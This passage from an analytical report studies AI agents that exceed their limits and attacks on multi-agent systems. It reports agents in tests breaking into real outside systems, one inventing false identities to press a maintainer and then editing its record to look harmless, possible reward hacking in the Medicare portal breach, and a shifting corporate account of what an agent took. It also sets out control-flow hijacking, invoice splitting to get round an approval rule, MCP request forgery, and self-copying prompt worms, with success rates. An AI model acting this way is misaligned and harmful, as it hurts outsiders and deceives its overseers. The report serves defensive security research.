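| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Same | Same | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one firm to enter more of its infrastructure |
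| Anthropic's internal research model, one run | Same | Same | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped |
| An OpenAI model tested by Irregular | Find hidden information in a simulation; you have no internet access | The internet, by mistake | Broke into a real website that shared its name with the fictional target, and used credentials it found |
| Seven models tested by AISI, 122 runs | Attack three simulated environments; several named systems are out of scope; no rules on using the internet | The internet, by design | Took 19 unapproved actions in 10 runs |

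Anthropic's three models started from the same false information but responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. The research model decided that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds it encouraging that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

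Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. That is persuasive for the early part of each run, because nobody had put real systems off limits and the models had reason to think everything they met was a practice target. It is less persuasive for Opus 4.7 after it recognised a real company, because permission to attack a practice network doesn't cover outsiders' systems. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed, because of the lengths it went to. It needed an email address to register an account for publishing the software, and at one point it tried to obtain money for a phone number so that it could get that address.

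AISI's case is stronger evidence of rogue conduct, because its staff had told the agents which networks they could attack. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

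Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, but the deception served the assigned task, so it isn't evidence of a separate, concealed aim. Persistence at the task explains more of the behaviour. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt so that the agent wrongly believed it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the permitted scope. But agents also exceeded that scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation. AISI also can't say when the agent understood that its actions affected real people.

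Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while working on a question about public spending. The agent ran on an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

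OpenAI had asked an agent how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics, according to the statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the agent had trouble getting the information and then took unauthorised actions. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

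It then gained access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands and wrote files there, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed individual patients' records.

This looks like persistence again, but this time the agent was not in a hacking exercise, so it could hardly have mistaken the portal for an authorised target. Reward hacking may also have contributed. OpenAI uses such questions to train models to find and analyse information, and if the scoring rewarded a correct answer however the model obtained it, training could have encouraged the break-in. Running the same question with the figures easy to find would show whether the difficulty of finding them contributed to the break-in, and changing the scoring would test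 whether reward hacking did.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the agent had been used "in an accidental way", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That describes what OpenAI intended, not how the agent went about the task.

OpenAI has changed its account of what the agent took. On 10 September the company told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. An Australian ministerial briefing repeated this, but OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the material retrieved. Early descriptions of such incidents can therefore be wrong even when the developer holds the records.

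### Do the prompts and scenarios cause the behaviour?

Irregular gave its agents instructions that might push a human employee into breaking rules. The lead agent was told "Do not take no for an answer!", and the backup agent was told not to accept errors for any reason. Irregular lists this kind of language among the likely causes of the behaviour. It reports no comparison runs without such language, so its experiments can't show how much of the behaviour the language explains.

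Irregular replies that developers often write such instructions because they help agents finish their work. If so, the risk is real even if it depends on the wording. The instructions also didn't tell the agents to break into anything, and a company that asks staff to be resourceful isn't giving them permission to commit burglary. Irregular doubts that telling agents to be "creative but not malicious" would reliably solve the problem.

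The software developer Simon Willison raises a different objection to AISI's result. He finds it entirely unsurprising that the agents attacked real targets, because AISI gave them open internet access and disabled the developers' filters. Those choices explain why the agents could reach outsiders and why no filter stopped them, but not why one agent invented false identities or why most runs under the same conditions stayed within scope. The five models other than Mythos 5 and Sol took no unapproved action in their 44 runs, although some may have been less capable.

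Artificial scenarios can also distort behaviour because an agent that thinks it is in an exercise may do things it would avoid if it knew that people could get hurt. Anthropic's research model, which stopped once it judged its target to be real, supports this. The behaviour of Opus 4.7 is evidence against it, as is the Medicare case, in which the task was an ordinary research question. Irregular also points to a coding agent that met an authentication barrier in February 2026 and found another way to take full control of the machine, though Irregular's source is a Reddit post. These cases suggest that rogue conduct also occurs without contrived prompts, but they do not show how much such prompts increase it.

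### From test rates to deployment

AISI has since run simulated tests of whether GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, would carry out supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people install. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

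In another simulation, the two models ranked in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's flagged actions included using a service's credentials to read workplace messages and altering a script to get past a safeguard. Both results can be true, because a model can behave better across a broad mix of work and worse in one demanding situation.

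How often an agent goes rogue in deployment depends on that mix. If situation *s* makes up a share *w_s* of an agent's work, and the agent goes rogue in a fraction *r_s* of those cases, the overall rate is the sum of *w_s* × *r_s* over all situations. AISI's 29.2% is an estimate of *r_s* for one simulated situation with the filters off. Suppose, for illustration, that an equally tempting situation arose in one task out of 10,000 and the same rate applied. That would add about 29 attacks per million tasks. Nobody has published the shares needed for a real calculation, and the 29.2% might not hold with different tools, instructions or safeguards.

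Dividing known incidents by the number of runs doesn't give a reliable rate. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but the total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and many of those may have offered no similar opportunity. Incident counts also miss anything that nobody notices. OpenAI identified the Medicare breach about two months after it happened, in a review of what Information Age describes as billions of runs, and Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without the company's email. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

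AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the conduct in its three incidents. Both are reasons to expect fewer such cyberattacks in deployment than in tests with the filters off. They are much weaker evidence that other rogue conduct will be rarer, because a cyberattack filter is not designed to stop two ordinary payments of £5,700.

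## What can be reached through a central coordinator?

In the purchasing system, the web reader can't make payments and the payment agent never opens web pages, but the orchestrator connects them. A thief who controls only a web page therefore has to get a request past the orchestrator. If the request gets through, the thief can draw on a bank account that the web reader can't access.

### What the orchestrator concentrates

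The orchestrator writes the plan, so it decides which steps a purchase needs and when the purchase is finished. It also routes the messages, so the payment agent receives only what the orchestrator passes on. The workers have to trust it, because a payment agent that questioned every instruction would be useless, and in a star network it can't check instructions with other workers. If the orchestrator also holds the passwords, it can act without the workers.

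This concentration also helps defenders. The orchestrator receives every report, so it can detect that the reader and the emailer have given different account numbers for the same supplier. Yang and colleagues note that a wider view makes attacks easier to spot and trace, but may also put sensitive records and control in one place.

Harm can pass through an orchestrator in three ways. An outsider can hijack it, it can go rogue, or it can remain uncompromised but pass a hijacked worker's request to an agent with more authority. Researchers have tested the third case most directly.

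### From a web page to a payment

Suppose a hostile supplier's page displays a notice that only customers who have paid a £400 deposit can see its prices, followed by an account number.

| Step | What the agent has in front of it | Why it looks valid | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader opens the page | A notice asking for a deposit | Reading suppliers' pages is its job | Nothing |
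| The orchestrator receives the report | "Prices unavailable until deposit paid" | The company's own reader sent it, in the usual format | The only source is a stranger's page |
| The orchestrator changes the plan | A new step: pay the deposit | Planners are supposed to deal with obstacles | The buyer never agreed to a deposit |
| The payment agent receives the order | "Pay £400 to this account" | It comes from the usual sender and is far below £10,000 | Where the request came from, and what the buyer wanted |

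No agent in this sequence breaks a rule. The payment agent would need the origin of the request and the purpose the buyer had approved, but the orchestrator dropped both when it condensed the report into a short order. Yang and colleagues point out more generally that a run can be unsafe even when every exchange in it is valid, because summarising or delegating has removed information that a later decision needed. Forwarding everything would not solve the problem, since the payment agent would then have to read the hostile page too.

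Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, call this control-flow hijacking, because the attacker changes which agent acts next. They distinguish the content that agents produce from the messages that coordinate their work, such as error notices and progress reports. The attack uses the coordinating messages. An orchestrator normally changes its plan when a worker reports an obstacle, so a false report can redirect it.

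This is another confused deputy problem, but it involves two agents: a reader that is trusted and a payment agent that has the authority to pay. The reader can start the sequence without obeying the page, simply by reporting accurately that the supplier wants a deposit, so this could happen even if the reader had passed every injection test.

### How often it worked

Triedman and colleagues tried the attack on three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. A user asked the system to look at a web page. The page led the system to download a file and, with a false error message, to run it. The file would have given an outsider control of the computer. The table shows how often the system tried to run the file with each model behind the agents.

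| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents take turns | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The rates for single models are the safest to use. Triedman and colleagues also give averages of 45 to 64% for the five systems, but the unweighted averages of these rows are higher, at 49 to 77%.

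The effect is clearest in systems built on GPT-4o. When a user directly asked for malicious code, these systems refused 72% of the time and never ran any. After reading the hostile page, they ran malicious code in 58 to 90% of attempts.

Some agents noticed the danger, but this didn't protect the system. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but still reported success to the orchestrator, which told the agent to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the agent that reads files wrote some instead. It added a note that nobody should execute the code, but a third agent did.

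A more capable orchestrator may make a multi-step attack more likely to succeed. In one CrewAI test, the attack required the system to compile a user's personal details, download a script and send the details out. When the malicious text was in a local file, the attack succeeded in 37% or 65% of runs with GPT-4o as orchestrator, depending on which model the workers used. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as orchestrator, the figures were 23% and 42%. Triedman and colleagues suggest that the stronger model completes multi-step attacks more reliably, as it does other work.

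The attack also worked when AutoGen's agents took turns in a fixed order, with no orchestrator choosing which acted next. Each agent could still see part of what the others had reported. A false report can therefore gain authority with or without a central coordinator. Later experiments compare the designs more carefully.

These models date from 2024 and the frameworks ran close to their default settings, so the rates are a poor guide to a system built in 2026. But the mechanism doesn't depend on those models, and it can work wherever a planner acts on its workers' reports without checking what those reports are based on.

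A check on whether each order fits the task would probably let the £400 deposit through, because paying a supplier is part of buying filters. Yang and colleagues trace the same kind of path in CFH-Hard, a set of control-flow hijacking tests in which outside content passes through trusted agents to one that can run code or send email. They conclude that the violation becomes clear only when somebody follows origin and authority through the whole run.

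Locking the plan before any agent reads outside text would stop the deposit, but it would also rule out a supplier that really requires one. Triedman and colleagues did not test defences, and they warn that some defences could block the changes of plan that make these systems useful.

### A hijacked orchestrator, and a rogue one

The orchestrator that pays the deposit is honest, so its summary to the buyer will probably mention the £400. A hijacked orchestrator could omit the payment. It could also send the payment agent more invoices, tell the emailer to cancel the real order, and discard any report that would expose the hijacking. The workers' limits, such as a list of approved payees, still hold if separate software enforces them.

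An outsider can take over an orchestrator with the same methods that work on any agent, and the orchestrator is more exposed than most agents because it reads every worker's report. The attacker may not need to manipulate the model. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes flaws that let forged instructions reach an agent's tools without the model running.

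The nearest evidence from the field concerns routers, services that pass an agent's requests to a model and return the answers. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) reports on a study of 28 paid and 400 free routers. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the commands the model had written for the agent's tools. The altered commands kept a valid format, so the agent's software accepted them. In another 17 cases, all among the free routers, somebody tried to use cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. One router behaved normally for 50 requests before it changed anything, so a short trial would not have caught it.

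Like an orchestrator, a router sits between a decision and the action that follows, and the study shows that some router operators, or people who have broken into their services, abuse that position. These routers were not captured orchestrators, though, because routers don't plan or assign work.

A rogue orchestrator is harder to catch because there is no hostile page to find or intruder to lock out, and its orders come from the right sender in the right format. It can also divide a forbidden action into permitted parts. If the company has two payment agents, the orchestrator can split an £11,400 invoice into two of £5,700 and send one to each. Both agents follow the £10,000 rule, but neither can see that the company has paid £11,400 without a manager's approval. In the single-agent version, the payment agent could see the whole invoice.

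Workers can refuse a task, but an orchestrator can ask again or ask another worker. In Irregular's simulated company, the lead agent kept asking until the analyst broke in. That lead agent is the closest case so far to a rogue orchestrator, although its instructions pushed it to persist.

Yang and colleagues reviewed 197 works and found little direct evidence about failures of the control layer, the part of a system that assigns work and enforces limits. They found more on attacks that spread between agents or manipulate group decisions. The one study they list as direct evidence concerns blocking behaviour that spreads from agent to agent, not the capture of a coordinator. More studies cover attackers who rewrite or reroute messages between agents. Baek and colleagues also found an imbalance in 22 attack studies that had released code, data or other materials, with most of the evidence coming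 from single agents. Few experiments have captured a coordinator and measured the damage, so the case for treating its capture as especially dangerous rests mainly on what it controls.

### The relay flaws of October 2026

Commercial and government software has a related weakness. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations repaired the same type of fault in their servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that agents use to call tools and data sources. An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, had told them about the fault. The organisations were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

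A faulty server accepts a web address from an agent and sends a request there without checking where the address leads. If a hostile page gives the purchasing system's reader the address of the company's internal supplier database, the server may fetch the records. An attacker couldn't reach the database from outside, but the database accepts the server's requests because the server is inside the network. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery, a known type of flaw in ordinary web software.

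Google's flaw scored 8.0 out of 10 for severity, while a related one at the security company Rapid7 scored 2.7, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass each other malicious commands through MCP"). Mohiuddin says that five US federal servers still have unresolved findings.

In May, Mohiuddin predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake if its cause was structural, and he regards the five repairs as confirmation. JPMorgan's case gives him some support, because its server descended from an Amazon project that never fetched the caller's address, so JPMorgan's version acquired the fault later. But he was looking for this fault, and without a count of the servers he examined, five repairs don't show how common it is.

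*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to an internet standards body, describes an attack it calls protocol pivoting. A planted instruction leads one agent to use a tool inside the company. That agent then delegates a task to a second agent through a different protocol, and the second agent inherits the trust placed in the first. The second agent then deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity. The French report *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* compares the gap between protocols to an unwatched corridor, because each protocol secures only its own entrance.

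The organisations' repairs confirm a weak point that such an attack could use, but they do not confirm the whole attack. Google's fix checks the addresses that its server contacts, and Weaviate's restricts one module to Google's own servers. Neither changes how one agent trusts another. The French and Russian reports describe demonstrations in which agents passed on malicious instructions, but Mohiuddin's own draft leaves movement across protocols for further analysis.

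Experts also disagree about whether the attack is new. Mohiuddin's May 2026 preprint, *Protocol Pivoting*, presents it as a new class of attack. According to the Russian report, Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers it a form of prompt injection. Vervier is right about the entry point, since the attack begins when an agent follows planted text. Mohiuddin adds a description of the route the text takes afterwards, but even that closely resembles control-flow hijacking.

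In 2025, Triedman and colleagues claimed that their attack was distinct from indirect prompt injection because three known injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. This is weak evidence because old, fixed attacks often fail where a newly written one succeeds. Their comparison also changed the attack text while keeping the same group of agents. Testing whether the group matters would require giving the same text to a single agent with all the same tools, a kind of comparison that Yang and colleagues recommend. If the single agent resists an attack that succeeds against the group, testing each agent for injection will miss part of the risk, even if the attack is classed as indirect prompt injection.

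### A hub with ten workers

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the hub. Suppose the hub directs ten workers. Each worker accepts a bad order from the hub with probability 0.5, and the hub accepts a bad report from a worker with probability 0.1.

Suppose a hub directs *n* = 10 workers, each worker accepts a bad order with probability *q* = 0.5, and the hub accepts a bad report with probability *r* = 0.1. An attacker who takes the hub gains 10 × 0.5 = 5 workers on average. An attacker who takes one worker has to get past the hub first, and then gains the hub and an average of half the other nine workers. The expected gain is 0.1 × (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 0.55 further agents. The general formulas are *nq* for an attack on the hub and *r*(1 + (*n* − 1)*q*) for an attack on a worker.

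The hub is thus worth about nine times as much to the attacker as a worker. The outcomes behind the average of 0.55 vary widely. Nine attacks in ten stop at the hub, and the rest gain the attacker 5.5 agents on average.

The company could spend its effort on the hub or on the workers:

| Improvement | Further agents lost if the attacker starts at the hub | Further agents lost if the attacker starts at a worker |
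|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.55 |
| The hub accepts half as many bad reports | 5 | 0.275 |
| Every worker accepts half as many bad orders | 2.5 | 0.325 |

Improving the hub alone protects better against a hijacked worker than making the same improvement to all ten workers, so the hub is the best single place to stop such an attack. But if the attacker controls the hub, a better check on the reports it receives doesn't help, and only the workers' caution or limits outside the agents can reduce the loss. If an attack were equally likely to start at any of the eleven agents, only one in eleven would start at the hub, but those attacks would account for 48% of the expected further losses.

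The 0.1 probability that the hub accepts a false report may be too low. In the Magentic-One test with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 58% of the time, and if every success required the orchestrator to accept a false report, it must have accepted one at least that often. At a probability of 0.58, a hijacked worker reaches about 3.2 further agents. Repeated attempts also raise the risk: even at 0.1, the hub has about an 88% chance of accepting at least one of 20 false reports if it judges each independently.

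Workers built on the same model may also respond alike. If a captured hub has a 50% chance of winning over each of ten workers, the probability that it wins over all ten is about 0.1% when their responses are independent and 50% when they are always identical. It wins over five on average in both cases, but a company that could survive losing five workers might not survive losing ten.

Finally, counting agents treats them all as equally dangerous, although only one may be able to spend money. In this example, an attacker gets a bad order past the payment agent 50% of the time by controlling the hub, but only 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5) by controlling the web reader. A list of approved payees, checked by software that neither agent can change, would lower both figures.

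## How does a compromise spread among agents that talk to each other directly?

Without an orchestrator in between, an agent can send a message straight to every other agent. The message may contain an instruction to pass it on, in which case the attacker only has to write it once. Suppose the manufacturer's emailer deals directly with suppliers' sales agents, and one of them sends a quotation ending with a paragraph that tells the recipient to paste it into every outgoing email. If the emailer obeys, a dozen other suppliers get the paragraph that afternoon, and their agents may send it to their own customers.

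Rule-breaking can also spread without any text that copies itself. Suppose the payment agents of several departments share a message board, and one posts that it got an invoice through by splitting it. The others may then start splitting theirs. These agents have gone rogue, whereas agents that obey the pasted paragraph are hijacked. Deleting every copy of the paragraph would end the hijacking, but the payment agents could split invoices again the next time a manager is on holiday.

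### A model of spread

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, applied a standard model of infectious disease to agents that talk in random pairs. If *p* is the share of agents that carry the attacker's message, and time runs in rounds of conversation, then

d*p*/d*t* = *b* · *p* · (1 − *p*) − *g* · *p*

The first term represents new infections. The transmission rate *b* is the number of agents that one infected agent would infect per round if all the others were healthy. It is multiplied by (1 − *p*) because sending the message to an agent that already carries it causes no new infection. The second term represents recoveries. The recovery rate *g* is the share of infected agents that lose the message in a round, because it drops out of their memory or somebody removes it.

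At the start almost every agent is healthy, so the infected share *p* changes by about (*b* − *g*) · *p* per round. The infection persists only if *b* exceeds *g*. It stops growing when new infections and recoveries balance, at *b*(1 − *p*) = *g*, or *p* = 1 − *g*/*b*.

If one of 1,000 agents is infected, with *b* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.1, the infection settles at 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 80% of the agents. It reaches half that level, 40%, after ln(799)/0.4 ≈ 17 rounds, or about 20 if infections happen once per round instead of continuously. After eight rounds, only about 24 agents carry the message, so the early spread looks harmless. Starting with one infected agent in a million would add only about 17 more rounds, because early growth is exponential.

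With *b* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.15, the infection dies out. Each infected agent passes the message to two-thirds of an agent on average before it recovers, so a typical outbreak reaches about three agents, including the first.

Partial defences may not end an infection when *b* is well above *g*. Blocking half of all transmissions in the first example lowers *b* to 0.25, but the infection still settles at 60% of agents. The company would have to block more than 80% of transmissions to end it. An outbreak can also die out early by chance, since the first infected agent may recover before it passes anything on. If infections and recoveries happen at random at the example's original rates, the outbreak dies out early 20% of the time (*g*/*b*).

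The equation assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. In a chain, a message reaches one new agent at a time. In a network with a few very busy agents, those agents tend to receive it early and pass it to many others. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) points to research on disease networks and on false news online as tools for studying these effects.

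The equation also treats all agents as equally easy to infect. If half of them ran a model that always ignored the message, the infection in the first example would settle at 30% instead of 80%. The equation also uses a constant rate of forgetting, although an agent may keep a message for one conversation or indefinitely, depending on where the agent stores it.

### The first self-copying attacks

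Gu and colleagues tested the model on simulated agents that ran LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can read images. Each agent kept an album of recent pictures. In every round the agents paired off. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and sent it to the other with a question, and the other agent saved the picture. The attackers altered one picture so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. The alteration made agents choose that picture over the others and produce a harmful sentence that the attackers had chosen.

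In groups of 256, about 90% of agents had produced the sentence at least once by the 16th round. An attacker who took over one agent per round by hand would have reached only an eighth of the group in 32 rounds. Agents recovered when newer pictures pushed the altered one out of the album, so smaller albums slowed the spread. When albums held two pictures, 90% of agents were producing the sentence at the same time after about 23 rounds, compared with 17 or 18 rounds when albums held ten.

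Gu and colleagues also simulated a million agents and infected almost all of them within 32 rounds. To save computation, they planted the picture in 1,024 agents at the start, although a caption in the paper describes a single one. By their formula, starting from one agent would have taken about 14 more rounds, even if every conversation transmitted the picture.

Mixing models did not protect the group. When half the agents ran LLaVA and half ran InstructBLIP, the attackers prepared a picture that worked on both models, and it infected nearly all the agents. Diversity therefore helps only against an attacker who hasn't prepared for every model in use. When the attackers made smaller changes to the picture, the attack sometimes failed because the agents carrying the picture stopped producing the exact sentence, although it still spread from album to album.

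Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, achieved a similar effect with ordinary text. Their message told an agent to drop its task, do something for the attacker and repeat the whole message to the next agent. It also had a space for stolen data. In one scenario, the theft took three agents, none of which could have completed it alone. A document reader picked up the message, a database agent added customers' details to it, and a coding agent sent the details out.

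The instruction to copy mattered most when each agent saw only part of the conversation. In that case, an injection without the instruction often failed to spread beyond the second agent in the chain. The instruction mattered less when all the agents saw the whole message history. It even made data theft by larger groups less successful, probably because each agent had to copy a long message correctly as well as do its part of the theft.

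Copying the message accurately also takes skill, so the attack worked better on GPT-4o than on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. When it failed on GPT-4o, the model had usually ignored the instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely ignored it, but more often garbled the message or did nothing. A more capable model can therefore be harder to infect but better at spreading the infection once infected.

In a second experiment, Lee and Tiwari put 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town, where they talked in random pairs. Before speaking, each agent retrieved the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10. It rated the attacker's message 1.94 on average, and the infection died out after about three turns. The attackers then added a sentence telling any model that rated the memory to give it a 10, and the model did so. This pushed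 the infection past the threshold for spreading, and it reached every agent in about 5 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50.

Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it lowered the attack's success by only 5%. Combining the label with a special symbol that marked agents' text stopped every attack Lee and Tiwari tried. The symbol alone had also stopped every attack until they wrote one to get around it, which succeeded 76% of the time, so an attack designed to get around the combination may also succeed.

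The third early attack, Morris II, targeted email assistants belonging to different people. Its creators, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, named it after a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that spread across the internet in 1988. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes their test on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. An assistant stored a poisoned email and later retrieved it while drafting a reply. It then copied the attacker's instructions into the reply, along with private details from its owner's mail.

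In one configuration, about one in five messages written this way compromised another assistant. At that rate, an assistant that sends more than five of them before somebody cleans it up infects more than one other on average, which is enough to keep the infection going. This assumes the recipients also use assistants that store and retrieve mail automatically. As with EchoLeak, the recipients don't have to click on anything.

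### Contagious blocking

A self-copying message can do damage without stealing anything. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one that makes an agent repeat a pointless action indefinitely and tell its neighbours to do the same. The group stops working while its owner keeps paying for computing time. The instruction looks harmless, so little in it would prompt a model to refuse.

Zhou and colleagues tried the attack on groups of 3, 5 and 10 agents built with AutoGen and a similar framework, Camel. In groups of ten, it blocked between 30% and 92% of the agents, depending on the model and the framework. It usually blocked more agents than an older attack that told agents to repeat their last action 100 times. But with GPT-3.5 Turbo on AutoGen, it blocked only 22% of the agents in groups of five, while the older attack blocked 74%. Each figure is an average of only ten runs.

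In the same study, arranging the agents in a star around a central hub gave little protection. The attack blocked 92 to 98% of the agents in a star, 78 to 88% in a chain and 67 to 75% in a randomly connected network. It also peaked sooner in the star, after about four turns compared with about six in the chain. A hub can contain an infection only by refusing to relay it. If the hub passes the message on like any other agent, every worker is at most two steps from the source, which would explain these results.

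### How an infection outlives its source

In *Agent Smith*, agents recovered automatically as new pictures arrived, but text saved in an agent's permanent files, such as notes and task lists, doesn't drop out this way. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, divide infection through such files into three steps. First, the agent writes the attacker's text to a file. Later, its software feeds the file back into the model. The model then acts on the text, for instance by posting it in a channel that other agents read.

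Text that an agent has saved does nothing until the agent rereads it while it has the authority to act. Zha and Wang draw attention to this rereading, whereas security engineers usually worry about who can write to a file. A task list that the agent checks on a schedule is especially useful to an attacker because the agent rereads it without being prompted. In tests on three open-source frameworks, Zha and Wang got a message to travel three steps between agents running on different software. They also optimised their messages to survive being summarised and reworded as agents passed them on.

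Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurements of this spread in *AgentWorm*. They attacked OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents, which has more than 40,000 active installations. An infected agent in a group chat persuades a newcomer to add some steps to the instruction file it loads at every start. Following those steps, the newcomer runs the attacker's command and passes the same steps to everyone it meets. The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network and counted a trial as a success only if the victim saved the steps, ran the command after a restart and passed the steps on. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, ranging from 40% with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

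| How the text reaches the next agent | Success, all five models | Average length of chain (limit of five agents) | Where the next victim gets the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link posted in the chat | 51% | 4.1 | The attacker's web page |
| A recommended add-on | 82% | 4.8 | A public marketplace for add-ons |
| Instructions typed into the chat | 55% | 3.0 | The infected agent itself |

The third route, typed instructions, lost strength because each agent reworded the text a little, so an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer. The web page and the add-on delivered an exact copy every time, but taking either one down should stop new infections by that route. Typed instructions have no central source to take down, and Zha and Wang's work on messages that survive rewording suggests that attackers could partly overcome this route's weakness.

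Agents that already carry the text stay infected after its source is removed. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the text was still in the file every time. In the equation, *g* is close to zero until a person intervenes. Even then, an infected peer can reinfect a cleaned agent, so a company that cleans its agents one at a time while they keep talking to each other may never clear them all.

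An infection can also spread through agents that do no damage themselves. When Zhang and colleagues barred the agents from running the attacker's commands, none ran them, but 70% still passed the text on. They call such agents asymptomatic carriers, and an owner who watches only for harmful commands would miss them. Running every tool in a sandbox, a sealed environment whose changes disappear at the end of the session, stopped the infection completely because the text never reached the permanent file.

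New agents can keep an infection going in a similar way. An orchestrator that starts worker agents gives them instructions and often notes or files. If these contain the attacker's text, the workers start out infected, and shutting down the orchestrator doesn't cure them. Cleaning only the workers isn't enough either, because the orchestrator can start more infected ones. Yang and colleagues point out that when a system creates its own agents, the share of malicious ones can change during a run, so a claim that the system tolerates a certain share of malicious agents means little unless somebody defines which agents are counted.

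If infected and healthy agents start copies of themselves at the same rate, copying raises the number of infected agents but not their share. If infected agents start copies faster, the difference in rates is added to *b* in the equation. For example, the infection with *b* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.15 died out. If each infected agent started one more copy every ten rounds than a healthy one, the effective transmission rate would be 0.2, and the infection would settle at 25% of agents. This is a calculated result that the experiments above didn't test, because they used fixed groups of agents.

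### From test networks to the open internet

All of these attacks ran in simulations or closed test networks. *Compositional Threat Analysis* says that Morris II shows such a worm is feasible, not that one has spread through public email. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes another demonstration, AgentHopper, which spread between coding assistants through the repositories where programmers share code. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind of threat, a worm that uses a language model to work out how to break into each new computer. This worm also ran only in a test network, and it can infect computers that aren't running agents.

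Laboratory results can't show whether anyone has released a self-copying message. A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that no one has, because the copies can look like ordinary business messages and the agents carrying them may do no visible damage.

The conditions for an outbreak exist. Zhang and colleagues examined settings files that OpenClaw users had published, including 36 backups and 14 active deployments. None of those 50 had turned on the sandbox or restricted the commands an agent could run. People who publish their settings may not be typical users, but the attack requires a large number of unprotected agents, not a majority.

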